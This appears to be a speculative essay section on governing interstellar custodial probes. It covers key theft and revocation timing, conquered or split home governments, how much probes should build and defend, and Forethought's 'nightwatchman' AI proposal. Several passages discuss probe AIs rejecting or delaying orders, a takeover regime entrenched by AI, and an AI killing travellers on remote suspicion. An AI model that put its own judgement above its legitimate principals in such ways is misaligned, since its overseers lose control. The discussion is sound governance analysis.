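If someone steals a key, people at home have to get a cancellation to the probes before they act on a forged instruction. In *KeySpace*, Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues (2024) simulated this in a network linking the Earth, the Moon and Mars, with local authorities that could confirm whether a key was still valid. On average, the cancellation protected every receiver about 105 seconds before the attacker's first message could arrive, but in the worst case it came 24 minutes too late. When the attacker disrupted half the transmissions on the links between worlds, the cancellation came 45 minutes too late on average and 108 minutes too late in the worst case.

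A message cancelling a stolen key might take billions of years to reach another galaxy, but it need not arrive long after the first forgery. No signal outruns light, so a forgery that uses a key stolen at home cannot arrive before light that left home at the moment of the theft, even if the thief has accomplices near the probe. If people at home notice the theft after ten years and immediately broadcast a cancellation, it will arrive at most ten years after the earliest forgery, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Expansion stretches that gap by the same factor as the signal's wavelength, so if the wavelength grows 18-fold, the ten years become 180.

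A probe therefore only has to wait before acting on an instruction, and the length of the wait depends mainly on how quickly people at home notice that a key has been stolen. A wait of a few thousand years would be short compared with the journey. The wait has to be longer if some keyholders live at other stars. If a key is stolen 100 light-years closer to the probe than home is, the forged instruction could get an extra 200 years' head start, because news of the theft takes 100 years to reach home and the cancellation takes another 100 years to cover the same distance back.

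A thief could also send a forged instruction just before the deadline, too late for a cancellation to reach the probe. The probe should therefore refuse any message that arrives later than a light signal sent from home well before the deadline would. A false date on the message would not help the thief, because the rule depends only on when the message arrives.

Even without a stolen key, an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again after home had changed its mind. A counter like the one in the CCSDS standard prevents this only if the probe has received the newer order. If home ordered a transfer to one claimant and then switched to another, an attacker who jammed the second message could make the first look current. Home could guard against this by broadcasting a signed notice of its latest order number every year, and probes could refuse to act without a recent notice. Every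 order should also name the galaxy it covers, so that nobody could use a genuine order for one galaxy to claim another.

Inside a galaxy, an attacker with stolen keys could send different orders to probes at different stars. Grasselli and colleagues call this equivocation when it happens on a communications network. In their solution, the receivers compare what they have received before any of them accepts it. In a test on a network in Rome, five parties handled 13 signed documents a second. A message between probes at opposite ends of the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years, which is still a short time for a custodian.

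### A valid signature from a conquered home

The checks described so far show only that someone used the right keys. A conqueror who held the keys could send the probes instructions that pass every check, and so could a corrupt government that had threatened the keyholders. The researcher in the 2021 online discussion had this kind of takeover as their main worry about beaming decisions out. They thought it more concerning than people at home going astray by themselves, because it could happen either at home or abroad. If a probe has a 1% chance of falling under someone else's control and home has a 5% chance, accepting orders from home raises the total risk to about 6%. A takeover at home would also affect every galaxy still waiting for a decision.

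The risk that someone will misuse the keys grows with time. If each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone who would misuse them takes power at home, the risk is 1% after a century and 63% after 10,000 years. The universe expands slowly enough that people would lose little by deliberating for a million years, but they could hardly expect to keep the keys safe for that long. Once they have sent a decision and the time for objections has passed, the keyholders should destroy the private keys and the probes should stop accepting orders, although people could then no longer correct a mistake.

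Probes could be built with some limits that no instruction could change. The draft custody terms already forbid the transfer of a world with intelligent inhabitants. A more general limit would let a message name owners and boundaries but never replace the probe's software. Software updates would let whoever controlled the transmitter undo everything the inspectors had checked before launch, though they would also let a light probe build a large telescope after landing and download a more capable mind from home. Fixed limits would prevent the worst orders, but they would make any mistakes in them permanent, and they would not stop an order that gave the galaxy to a tyrant without breaking them.

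Waiting periods help if the takeover is temporary. Suppose a regime that has seized the keys has a 2% chance of losing power each year. About 98% of such regimes would fall within 200 years, so a probe that required home to repeat an order every year for 200 years would ignore most of them. But a regime that used AI to stay in power could outlast any reasonable wait. Objecting should take fewer signatures than transferring a galaxy, perhaps three instead of five, because the rightful holders may recover only some of their keys, though this would also let any three holders block a decision they disliked.

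Spreading the keyholders among several star systems would make a lasting conquest harder. An invader would need years or decades to reach the next holder, who could warn the probes first. This protects better against armies than against a hostile AI that can spread by radio or an ideology that wins over five of the seven settlements. Settlements may also die out over thousands of years. If fewer than five survived, nobody could send a valid order and the default rule would apply.

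A probe could also judge for itself whether an instruction is genuine. People at home could broadcast a full public record from the day of launch, including debates, votes and news from many independent sources. A conqueror could falsify the record from the takeover onwards but could not change the part already sent. The probe could look for signs of a coup, such as critics who suddenly fell silent, although a capable conqueror would fake convincing critics too.

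The probes could also carry simulated copies of trusted people, who could judge whether people at home might plausibly have given an order. Copies that never changed might reject an order that reflected a thousand years of moral progress, but letting them change would gradually make them worse guides to what people at home would want.

The more freedom a probe has to reject orders, the closer its AI comes to owning the galaxy. A reasonable limit is to let the AI delay an order or ask for more signatures, but never choose a different owner. That still requires a loyal AI, because if it delayed an order until the stated date, ownership would be decided by the default rule.

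The four remedies work best together. Spreading the keys makes a takeover less likely, a long wait defeats many of the takeovers that still happen, and fixed limits reduce the harm from those that last. The fourth remedy, the probe's own judgement, is the hardest to verify before launch, so the design should rely on it least.

### Two successors with valid keys

Suppose home splits into two governments after a civil war, and each claims to be the lawful successor. If they divide the original seven keys between them, requiring five signatures prevents conflicting orders, since two groups cannot each have five of seven. But if both have copies of all the keys from the same archive, each could send a validly signed order with the same serial number that gives the galaxy to its own people.

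If probes obeyed whichever order arrived first, the result would depend on where the probes were. If the two governments were ten light-years apart and transmitted at the same moment, each one's order would arrive first in the half of the sky on its own side. A government that transmitted five years late would be first in only a quarter of the sky, and one that was more than ten years late would be first nowhere. Both would have a reason to send an order as soon as the war began, before anyone had tried to resolve it. If the latest order counted instead, they would keep sending new ones until the deadline.

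Splitting the galaxy between rival governments would offer half of it to anyone who could copy the keys and set up a government. The probe may also be unable to decide which government is lawful, because the records may not contain an answer. In 1378, for example, the Catholic cardinals elected a pope, then declared that a mob had coerced them and elected another. Largely the same electors had chosen both men, and Europe's rulers mostly took sides according to their alliances. The dispute lasted until 1417, when a council with support from both camps produced a single pope.

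A probe could require a similar settlement. It would treat two conflicting orders as no decision and keep the galaxy in custody until it received one order signed by both governments. They would have to sign with new keys, each certified separately with their old keys. Neither government could then win by transmitting first. But either could still block the other, and a party favoured by the default rule would gain by stealing the keys and faking a conflict. The probe could reduce that incentive by carrying out whatever the two orders had in common. For example, if both gave the same thousand stars to a third group, that group could have them while the rest stayed in custody.

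## How much probes should build and defend before ownership is settled

A probe may wait billions of years for a valid order, and it has to build something in the meantime. The draft custody terms allow only what it needs to keep working, guard the region and receive instructions. A radio dish on one asteroid would fit that wording, but a cautious AI could also read it as allowing weapons at every star. So the terms need to limit how much a probe can build. The right limit depends on what each addition protects and what it takes from the eventual owner.

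### From a beacon to full industry

The least a probe could build is a listening beacon, with an antenna, an archive and a repair shop on one small asteroid. It could instead build one defended base, with lasers and enough solar collectors to catch a thousandth of its star's light. A more ambitious plan would put a sentinel at every star to watch for newcomers and stop them from taking over. The most ambitious plan is full industry, with a Dyson swarm around every star.

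The table assumes a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 100,000 light-years across, and copies that travel at 80% of light speed. It also uses Sandberg's figure of about 40 years to put a new system's resources to work.

| Activity | What it protects | What it uses | Time to full industry after an order | What the owner can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening beacon | Only the ability to receive an order | One asteroid a kilometre wide | Up to 125,000 years | Almost anything |
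| One defended base | One star system | A thousandth of a planet like Mercury | Up to 125,000 years | Almost anything outside that system |
| A sentinel at every star | Every system, against machines that have just landed | 100 billion small asteroids, with less than half of Mercury's mass in total | Up to 100,000 years | Any use, but no system is untouched |
| Full industry | The whole galaxy, against most attacks | At least one planet in every system | None | Who benefits, but not whether to build |

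Sentinels have to be justified on security grounds, because they would hardly speed up the handover. An order takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy even at light speed, and sentinels would save only about 25,000 years compared with sending out copies after the order arrived.

A single base gives very little security. Suppose a rival probe lands 50,000 light-years from the base and starts to spread at 80% of light speed. The base detects the landing 50,000 years later, and by then the rival's copies have spread 40,000 light-years.

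How far apart the sentinels can be depends on how fast a newcomer grows. The researcher behind the space-conflict model discussed earlier guesses that a landed probe stays vulnerable for about 20 years. A sentinel nine light-years away would see the landing after nine years and could get a machine there in another 11 at 80% of light speed. Near the Sun, a sphere of that radius holds about a dozen stars, so one sentinel might cover roughly ten. But if a one-tonne factory doubled every month, it would outweigh a kilometre-wide asteroid in about two and a half years. The sentinel would then have to be within about one light-year, so most of the galaxy would need one at every star.

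### What starting small costs

Filling a galaxy takes far less time than reaching it. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) calculates that even at 1% of light speed, probes could explore the Milky Way in about 10 million years. With hops of 100 light-years, each flight takes 10,000 years, so stopping for 1,000 years to make copies adds only a tenth to the time. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites Frank Tipler's range of 4 million to 300 million years. The number of systems to settle is not an obstacle either. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) points out that one settled system can become 100 billion in about 36 doublings.

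A probe launched today at almost light speed would take 16 billion years to reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away. If the custodian there built only a beacon and then received an order to develop everything, the delay would be as follows.

| How the custodian fills the galaxy | Time | Compared with the journey |
|---|---|---|
| Direct launches at 80% of light speed | 125,000 years | 0.0008% |
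| Short hops at 1% of light speed | 10 million years | 0.06% |
| Slow end of Tipler's range | 300 million years | 1.9% |

A galaxy like the Milky Way radiates less than a millionth of its mass-energy as starlight in 10 million years, so the owner would lose almost nothing from a delay that long. Often there would be no delay at all. If the probe flies at 99% of light speed and listens for orders on the way, any order sent from home within roughly 100 million years of the launch reaches it before it lands, and it could build what the owner wants from the first day.

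Building little at first is a disadvantage only if someone else wants the galaxy. One online essay describes probes that gather material and multiply in flight, so that they arrive across a whole galaxy at once. A critic replied that accelerating everything they collected to their own speed would take an enormous amount of energy. But a rich rival could get much the same result by sending thousands of ordinary probes to each galaxy. If these arrived 10,000 years after a custodian had landed at the centre and started copying itself, the copies would have covered 8,000 light-years in every direction, or about 3% of the disc, whereas a custodian that had built only a beacon would hold one asteroid.

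So if sentinels are needed, the custodian should send them out as soon as it lands, because a beacon that waited for signs of a rival before expanding would start too late.

### Burning the cosmic commons

A worse possibility is that rivals use up everything they reach to get to the next place sooner. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) works out when this would happen. In its model, whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it. Colonists land, grow, launch "seeds" at other stars and repeat this for many generations. Their values vary enough that some colonists care mainly about staying at the frontier, and after enough generations only the descendants of those colonists are found there.

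If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the trip, the number of colonies grows in each generation by a factor of

$$G=\frac{N}{A}.$$

At the frontier, *G*, the number of surviving seeds per colony, falls to 1. If it were higher, colonists could give up some of the extra seeds to leave earlier or fly faster, and their descendants would pull ahead. Competition therefore leads colonists to trade the whole surplus for speed, until each colony is replaced by just one other.

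Tougher seeds become very valuable too. Suppose seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light-year, and colonists must send a trillion for one to get through. If seeds faced half that risk, colonists would need only a million, and halving it again would cut the number to a thousand. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to build anything lasting.

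A 2012 reply about patient and expansionist civilisations first suggested leaving decisions until after launch. The extra instruction to create good lives later would slow the patient side's probes by only about a trillionth. In an endless universe, even that would eventually make the patient side lose. But its probes would have to travel 10 trillion light-years, about 600 times the radius of the reachable universe, to fall ten light-years behind. Error-correcting codes can also keep the instruction from changing as the probes copy themselves. Once few unclaimed galaxies are left, nobody gains much by burning more stars for speed, so the patient civilisation can switch to its real aims.

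Hanson agreed in a comment that patient settlers could end up with a large share, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply's writer thought self-control would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Another commenter doubted that anyone would instruct probes to create good lives, since the builders would not benefit personally, and worried that defending captured stars might use up the resources meant for those lives. A third asked whether civilisations that cared only about expansion would win by turning all their resources into more probes. The writer answered that patient settlers would also prioritise probes, and would stop building them when extra ones no longer gained them much.

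That answer does not help a custodian. The patient settlers in the 2012 argument would burn resources too, for as long as doing so brought them noticeably more territory. A custodian can travel from home as fast as they do, but it cannot burn as much after it lands, because it has a duty to preserve what it holds.

The race may use up far fewer resources than Hanson feared. Sandberg notes that settlers in the 1998 model travel in short hops, so competition acts over many generations, whereas probes sent directly from home to every galaxy need only a few. Fuel is also easy to get. To fly so fast that the background radiation of space would produce showers of particles when it hit their ships, settlers would have to collect material from a region 464 times as wide as they would need for 87% of light speed, but that region is still small compared with the territory they could reach. Sandberg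 finds that heavier spending makes sense only for settlers sending probes through very dangerous space, or for rivals already at top speed who send extra probes to improve their chances of winning.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. An agreement before launch to limit the number of probes per galaxy would remove the reason to send extra probes for a small chance of claiming one, and would probably save more resources than any defences a custodian could build afterwards.

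### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought would enforce such limits after launch as well. Its August 2026 proposal develops a suggestion in the supplement to *AI 2040* that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. The proposal is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else. The proposal is separate from the night-watchman essay about keeping peace between the major powers.

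Enforcement has to be local because a central government could not govern across interstellar distances. Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Even at light speed, a message to the nearest star would take more than four years.

Under the proposal, no probe could leave the solar system without a nightwatchman, except perhaps one that was very slow or unable to copy itself. In each new colony the nightwatchman would keep enough power to defeat everybody else combined. To do that it might have to watch industrial growth and check that any new superintelligence was either on its side or unable to interfere. It would also:

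- stop probes from leaving without a copy of itself, or in breach of rules against wasteful racing;
- prevent a short list of acts, such as seizing others' property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or triggering a physical disaster that could destroy other galaxies;
- monitor and enforce contracts between star systems, if the parties asked it to;
- possibly collect taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens.

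The contracts would allow new kinds of trade. Suppose someone on Earth creates happy minds that a partner in Andromeda cares about, and in return the partner runs copies of that person there. If the partner cheats, the news takes more than two million years to reach Earth. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check from the start that the partner is keeping the deal.

Legitimate authorities could send new rules after a vote, or warnings about newly discovered dangers. Forethought expects few such warnings, because people would probably have learned most of the relevant physics before leaving home. It accepts that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant colonies off from updates.

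Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and all time, to be well below one. Sandberg counts 10²² stars in the reachable universe, so each nightwatchman would need a lifetime chance of failure below one in 10²². Backups, error correction and proofs about software might help, but nobody has built a system nearly that reliable.

Forethought acknowledges that the rules could be too hard or too easy to change and that identical designs could share bugs, as discussed earlier. The surveillance would also make life worse for people who value privacy or self-government, since it might have to cover every large factory. Forethought would limit it to the gravest harms, and suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once expansion had separated the galaxies for good. The separation would contain a physical disaster, but with the nightwatchmen off, nobody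 could stop a cruel society from creating suffering in its own galaxy. Forethought's support for the scheme depends on strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

A nightwatchman and a custodian need similar technology but have different jobs. A nightwatchman polices settlers who already have a right to be in a place, while a custodian holds an empty region for a future owner. Forethought would delay launches until people had settled the rules, but a custodian leaves before then. It has nobody to police for most of its service, so it needs much less surveillance. After the handover, it could become the new colony's nightwatchman, but only if its makers had agreed on that role and given it the necessary rules. Forethought warns that a colony could outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late, and sending custodial probes without rules for settlers could create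 that problem.

A commenter on Forethought's proposal suggests learning by experiment before anyone leaves the solar system. People would increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat this about seven more times. Waiting loses so few galaxies that there would be plenty of time.

### When a custodian may use force

A custodian might respond to a newcomer by excluding it, warning it, disabling its equipment or destroying it. Excluding every newcomer is the easiest rule to program, but it would turn away researchers and inspectors, whom the draft terms allow in. It would also make the custodian behave most like an owner.

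A warning should come first whenever there is time, and there usually is. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the weakness of invasion ships, which must carry fuel for braking and so take far more resources to send than missiles. By Sandberg's figures, even a ship with a perfect engine must leave home with 3.7 times its final mass to stop from 87% of light speed.

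Braking also helps distinguish visitors from missiles. In a 2026 summary of Millidge's analysis, Rob Wiblin writes that a braking fleet's exhaust would be visible for thousands of years, but that assumes gentle braking. A ship that could withstand deceleration equal to Earth's gravity would need only about a year to stop from 80% of light speed, and would start braking less than a light-year away. The custody terms should therefore require visitors to announce themselves and start braking at least a stated distance away, such as ten light-years.

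The custodian could push aside anything approaching at full speed. This would do little extra harm to a passenger ship whose engine had failed, because the ship could not have stopped anyway. It would also take little energy. A laser pushing a 15-tonne missile sideways over its last light-year would need less than a ten-thousandth of the missile's launch energy to make it miss by the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

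A machine that has already landed and begun to copy itself is more urgent. If it doubles every month, it will outgrow the sentinel in about two and a half years. The sentinel could spend the first weeks asking it to stop, and then disable its factories and launchers.

The custodian should destroy only machines that have no minds aboard and keep copying themselves after it has tried to disable them. Rivals could exploit this limit by putting a few people on every factory ship. If they do, the custodian should dismantle the factories but leave the living quarters, and give the people the fixed allowance that the draft terms would grant to settlers.

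Letting the AI weigh harms and benefits case by case would be dangerous. If it valued a galaxy at a trillion lives, it would destroy a ship carrying 1,000 people on a one-in-a-billion suspicion that they meant to take the galaxy. The rules should depend on what a visitor physically does, such as building a second factory, not on guesses about its plans. Some thieves would get further before the AI acted, but the AI would kill far fewer innocent travellers.

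### How defences look to a rival

The strongest defences would be hard to distinguish from preparations for conquest. Wiblin says that defenders have the advantage only if they have prepared and spread across their galaxy. The best-protected civilisation would pull hydrogen out of its stars and move it to billions of habitats on random paths. It would place sensors far outside the galaxy, lay minefields of dust and keep hidden forces ready to strike back. A rival who saw this in a galaxy supposedly held in trust would have good reason to think that somebody had taken it.

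Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* describes a similar problem for the US Space Force: a security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Goodman recommends designing technology and doctrine for defence, and sharing more information. A custodian could design for defence, but sharing information would do less to reassure its neighbours, because news from the next large galaxy is usually millions of years old. They would have to rely on what they had verified before launch.

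An essay in Nautilus argues from international relations theory that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the essay's writer, calls the writer's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. The disagreement matters less for a custodian than for settlers, because a custodian has no population to feed or avenge. It can do without forces for striking back, which could not restore a stolen region anyway. This would weaken deterrence but remove the part of its defences that most resembles preparation for war.

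Limiting a custodian's power supply would give rivals only limited reassurance. A full swarm of solar collectors around a star could launch Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion fleet in six hours, so collectors that caught a millionth of the star's light could do it in about 680 years. Over billions of years, even a small base could save up enough energy to launch a fleet for itself. Banning launchers would reassure rivals more. The custodian would first need a launcher to send out its sentinels, but with a thousandth of a star's light, it could launch 100 billion of them in under 50 years. The terms should then require it to dismantle the launcher, with the sentinels watching for any attempt to rebuild it.

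All of this assumes that defence is easier than attack. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that destructive technology will eventually overcome any defence. Stone puts the chance that self-replicating weapons could end a galaxy-wide civilisation at 75%, but calls such numbers guesses. If attack does turn out to be easier, visible sentinels and bases would become targets, and each side would be tempted to strike first.

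A custodian in that position would do better to hide. It could scatter 1,000 silent beacons through the galaxy, each with the custody terms and a small factory. Even if an attacker had an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that at least one survived would be 99.996%. But a hidden beacon could not keep anyone out. It could only preserve the record of the claimants' rights and start again if the attacker left, so the claimants would have to prevent the attack by agreement before launch.

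### Acts the owner cannot undo

A limit on the total mass probes use would not be enough, because some small acts close off more choices than large ones. Taking a kilometre-wide asteroid from a system like ours, which has more than a million, would matter only to someone who wanted the system completely untouched. Taking apart its only planet with an ocean would destroy something no owner could rebuild, even with all the original atoms. The probe should use the most common material first, and record and sample whatever it breaks up.

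Dismantling stars would give the best protection, according to Wiblin, but a custodian should never do it without an order, because an owner who wanted the stars left alone could not get them back. An owner who wanted the material would lose very little if the stars were left burning, since that uses up less than 0.1% of their mass. Sandberg cites an argument that using resources too early can reduce the computing they make possible by a factor of 10³⁰, because computing takes much less energy once the universe is colder. If that is right, the owner may care far more about unused matter than about early construction.

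Creating minds is harder to reverse than dismantling a planet, because a mind may have a claim of its own. A sentinel at each of 100 billion stars would require 100 billion AIs, about 12 for every person alive today. If they were conscious, they might suffer during the wait, and the owner could not simply switch them off at the handover. In the comments on the 2012 argument, one reader worried that a probe running out of energy might experience something like starvation. The writer thought most of a probe's machinery would do too little computing for such suffering to outweigh other moral concerns, but the reader replied that the software managing that machinery might do much more computing.

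The custodian could reduce the problem by giving most sentinels simple software that detects a landing and wakes a more capable AI. This would need careful testing, since software simple enough to have no experiences might also be easy to fool. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for early work on the rights of digital beings and on claims to resources beyond the Earth. A custody agreement would need that work before it could set the number of sentinels, because each one might be a claimant as well as a guard for the future owner.
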